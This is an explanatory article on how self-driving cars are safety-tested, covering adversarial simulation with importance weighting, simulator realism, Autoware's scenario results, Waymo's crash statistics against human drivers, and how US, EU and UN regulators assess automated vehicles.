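Feng and colleagues tested two simulated cars, one that follows hand-written rules and one trained by reinforcement learning. Each test covered 400 metres of motorway, and they kept testing until they knew the crash rate to within about 30%.

| | Rule-based car | Car trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per crash | 513,000 | 1,540,000 |
| Tests needed in natural traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
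| Tests needed in altered traffic | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Speed-up | about 500 times | about 6,000 times |

The method saves most on the safer car, because that car takes so long to crash in natural traffic. The speed-up is uncertain. When the researchers repeated the altered tests ten times with different values of ε, the rule-based car needed between 114,000 and 185,000 tests on average, more than in the table, and the other car needed between 2,270 and 9,400, far fewer.

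In altered traffic, the second car crashed in 4.6% of the tests. One crash per 1.54 million miles is about one per 6.2 million tests, so each crash in altered traffic counted, on average, as roughly 1/285,000 of a crash. After weighting, the rates for five types of crash agreed with those from natural traffic. This is good evidence that the weighting works, but both sets of rates come from the same simulator, so their agreement can't show that the simulator matches a real motorway.

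Feng and colleagues compare the rule-based car with American drivers, who average 479,000 miles between motorway crashes, and conclude that the car is about as safe. The comparison favours the car because its simulated traffic came from recordings made in daylight on dry roads, whereas real drivers also crash at night and in the rain.

### A real car among virtual ones

The team's next study, which *Nature* published in 2023, used deep reinforcement learning to train the hostile traffic. Rarity gets in the way here too. Most moments on the road contain nothing for an adversary to learn from, and they add noise. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, proved that if only a fraction ρ of the data is informative, learning from everything gives an estimate with at least 1/ρ times the variance of one that uses the informative part alone. At one useful moment in a million,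 that is a million times the variance. (The proof assumes that the informative moments are no noisier than the rest, which is most plausible early in training.)

*Dense reinforcement learning*, the 2023 method, therefore drops the uneventful stretches and learns from the critical ones. Liu and Feng warn against treating only crashes as critical, because near misses show what the driver did right.

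Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports a 99.99% reduction in test miles, or one mile in place of 10,000. The release's headline gives only a thousandfold reduction in time and cost.

The researchers also tested real cars on an urban track in Ann Arbor and a motorway track in Ypsilanti. The surrounding vehicles were virtual, so they could repeat dangerous manoeuvres without damaging anything. This removes one part of the reality gap, since the tested car brakes and steers with its own tyres on real asphalt. However, the other drivers' behaviour is still modelled. The tests also barely exercise the cameras and lidar, because virtual cars can't reflect light and the software presumably receives their positions directly.

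### If the natural frequency is wrong

All the weights depend on p, the natural probability. In the cut-in example, p was one in 10,000 drives. If real drivers cut in once in 2,000 drives, each crash should have counted as 5/100 instead of 1/100, and the true rate is ten crashes per 100,000 drives instead of two. More simulation wouldn't correct this error. A million simulated drives would reduce the chance error to about 2%, but the estimate would still be five times too low.

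Such mistakes are easy to make with rare events. If a manoeuvre appears three times in the recordings, its true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to almost three times the observed frequency. A manoeuvre that never appears gets a probability of zero, so the test leaves it out, as CVaR training would.

Simulated cars can also drive more neatly than real ones. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* gives the example of a roundabout with one vehicle circulating and another about to enter. If the simulator gets the distances between them wrong, it can produce too few crashes and make the tested car look safer than it is. Liu and Feng add that for behaviour with a probability of about one in a million, even a tiny absolute error matters.

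One check is whether simulated human drivers crash as often as real ones. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test town. Their simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The mix of crash types and locations was also close to that in Ann Arbor.

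This is a much better basis than matching only speeds and distances, as the 2021 study did. But a simulator that gives the correct crash total for human drivers may still give the wrong one for a self-driving car, which may fail in situations that people find easy. Suppose the simulator has far too few pedestrians stepping out between parked cars. Human drivers rarely hit them anyway, so their total hardly changes, but a self-driving car that can't recognise these pedestrians would look much safer than it is.

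In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) select test cases from a very large collection of recorded driving, looking for a set that represents ordinary driving and also covers high-risk situations. Starting from recordings avoids some errors in modelling behaviour, but these tests also omit any event that nobody recorded.

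### A car that crashes every 332 miles

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, a free self-driving system, in their simulated town. It crashed 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

Simulation is much better at showing that a car drives far worse than a person than at showing that it drives slightly better. Even if dangerous events were five times too frequent in the simulation, Autoware would still crash about 200 times as often as a person. But an error of 20% in those frequencies could by itself make a car appear 20% safer than a person.

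The researchers also put Autoware through 14 set situations, rather like a driving test. They graded each case by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a crash and compared this with how hard human drivers brake. Cases beyond anything people managed count as infeasible, so the test has its own definition of a solvable scenario, although it considers only braking and ignores swerving. Each case ran three times, and one crash in any case meant failing that situation. Autoware passed six of the 14. These are some of the results:

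| Situation | Cases | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crossing | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle strays into the car's lane | 51 | 71% |
| Another vehicle turns left | 99 | 56% |
| The car turns right | 37 | 32% |
| The car merges into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 36 | 0% |
| The car follows another | 40 | 0% |
| Pedestrian uses a crossing | 50 | 0% |

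The researchers deliberately included many high-risk cases, so these percentages aren't crash rates for real roads. Autoware was strikingly cautious in the tests it passed. It over-reacted to 81% of the cut-ins and followed other cars at needlessly large distances, yet it still hit pedestrians in harder situations.

Adversarial tests could also direct attention to the wrong dangers. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Most driving is ordinary, so most crashes would happen in ordinary driving even if unusual situations were far riskier per mile. But the figure is a good reason to test ordinary driving as well, as the 14 situations do.

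### Do simulated failures happen on a physical car?

The best check would be to repeat simulated cases on a track with the same software, including both cases in which the car crashed and cases in which it didn't. The cases without a crash matter more for safety, because a crash that the simulator missed may happen on the road, while a simulated crash that doesn't recur on the track wastes some of the developers' effort.

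Liu and colleagues tested a Lincoln running Autoware at Mcity and found that Autoware should do more to stay out of dangerous situations. They also tested a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving in two of the 14 situations, one with a vehicle and one with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, and it passed both at several levels of risk. They had limited resources and wanted to show that such tests are feasible. The Tesla had no simulated result to compare with, and two situations are too few to show how well Autoware's simulated failures predict its physical ones.

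Some simulated failures should carry over to real roads more reliably than others. A fault in the program's decisions will probably recur on any car that runs the same program and receives similar inputs. For example, Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts in simulated tests, and the developers traced the problem and fixed it. A near miss of 20 centimetres in simulation could become a collision on a track, because the outcome depends on tyres, brakes and delays.

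A small number of track tests also gives an imprecise estimate of the failure rate. If a car passes 30 randomly chosen cases that were safe in simulation, the true failure rate among such cases could still be almost 10%. Reweighting doesn't solve this. The number of track tests is nearly always strictly limited, and *Few-Shot Scenario Testing* notes that importance sampling may not reach an accurate value under that constraint.

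### Fifty million miles without a driver

Waymo's robotaxis have now driven enough on public roads to support some claims without a simulator. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared them with human drivers in the same places and years and found that the robotaxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

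Most of the work went into making the two crash counts comparable. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as a scraped underside, while people don't report about half of all crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Across all companies, only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on met that standard. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes while driving without a human driver, over about 50 million miles.

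That gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, and Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the human figure as 4.06. With only 64 crashes to count, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere between about 1.0 and 1.6, still far below the human rate. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes, so the researchers' judgements about reporting would have to have wrongly excluded nearly 140 to account for the difference.

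The advantage varied a lot between cities, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026):

| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher (small sample) |

A single national figure would therefore be a poor guide to results in a new city. The study also ends in 2024. By early 2026, Waymo served the public in ten American cities, and its software will have changed since the study.

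Fifty million miles is too short a distance to compare death rates reliably. Human drivers would cause about half a death on average over that distance, so a car as dangerous as a human driver would have a 58% chance of causing none. Serious injuries are common enough to compare. Waymo's safety page reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its human benchmark, a difference of 55 crashes, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo chose the benchmark, but the IIHS result also shows a reduction, with 81% fewer injury crashes.

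None of this is evidence for adversarial training or any other specific method. The IIHS study compares finished self-driving cars with human drivers, and a low crash rate could come from better sensors, careful mapping, the choice of streets or the training. Waymo's generated scenes show that its engineers simulate rare events, but not that they train the driving software against an adversary.

### Faults that a crash count misses

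In December 2025, Waymo filed a software recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses whose lights were flashing. A car that does this usually hits nobody, so the fault would hardly affect a crash rate. Simulation would reveal the fault only if somebody had programmed the bus, its lights and the rule against passing it.

Another gap is that Feng and colleagues' simulations, like most in this field, end at the first collision, so they omit what the car does next. That can make injuries worse, as it did in San Francisco in 2023, when a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and then dragged them about 20 feet.

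Braking is harder to score, because it prevents some crashes and causes others. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation of the robotaxi company Zoox in 2024 after two of its test cars braked suddenly and motorcyclists rear-ended them. Zoox later recalled the software. A test that counts only collisions in which the car hits something would reward sudden braking.

Waymo's record shows no such problem overall. Its cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into them from behind 40% less often. The second reduction is smaller, as expected, because a car has less control over the driver behind it. The 40% figure also doesn't rule out that needless braking caused some crashes. To study such crashes in simulation, researchers need following drivers who react as slowly as real ones, because sudden braking looks harmless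 when the traffic behind always stops in time.

### What regulators accept

American regulators mostly judge driverless cars by how they perform on the road. Since 2014, California has required companies that test them to report crashes, and NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021. Neither requires companies to report their mileage, according to IIHS. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles, but other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates. IIHS considers the current system too weak to monitor a large expansion, and Teoh and colleagues call their own method of reading every report unsustainable.

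The federal vehicle standards regulate components and equipment and, as Feng and colleagues noted in 2021, don't test whether a car drives well. The changes that NHTSA announced in September 2025 also concern equipment, adapting the rules on gear selection, windscreens and lighting to vehicles without a driver's controls. Even a good simulated crash rate has no obvious place in such standards. Liu and colleagues want independent testers to assess how well cars drive, using a programme like theirs, which treats the car as a black box so companies don't have to reveal their software.

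Under the European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, a manufacturer may use virtual tests as part of its evidence if it first shows that its simulation tools are credible, including by comparing their results with physical tests. The regulation also includes a suggested target of at most one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the same arithmetic as RAND's, demonstrating that on the road would take about 30 million hours without a death, so a manufacturer could hardly do it before selling the vehicle.

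United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, uses a model of a competent and careful human driver to decide which crashes are unavoidable. The model driver needs 0.75 seconds to start braking after recognising a dangerous cut-in and then brakes at up to 0.774 g. The automated car has to avoid the collisions that this driver would avoid. Unlike the expert in AlignADV, the model driver can't look into the future, so it is a fairer test of whether a scenario is solvable. However, it never swerves, so a crash that a person could have avoided by steering may still count as unavoidable.
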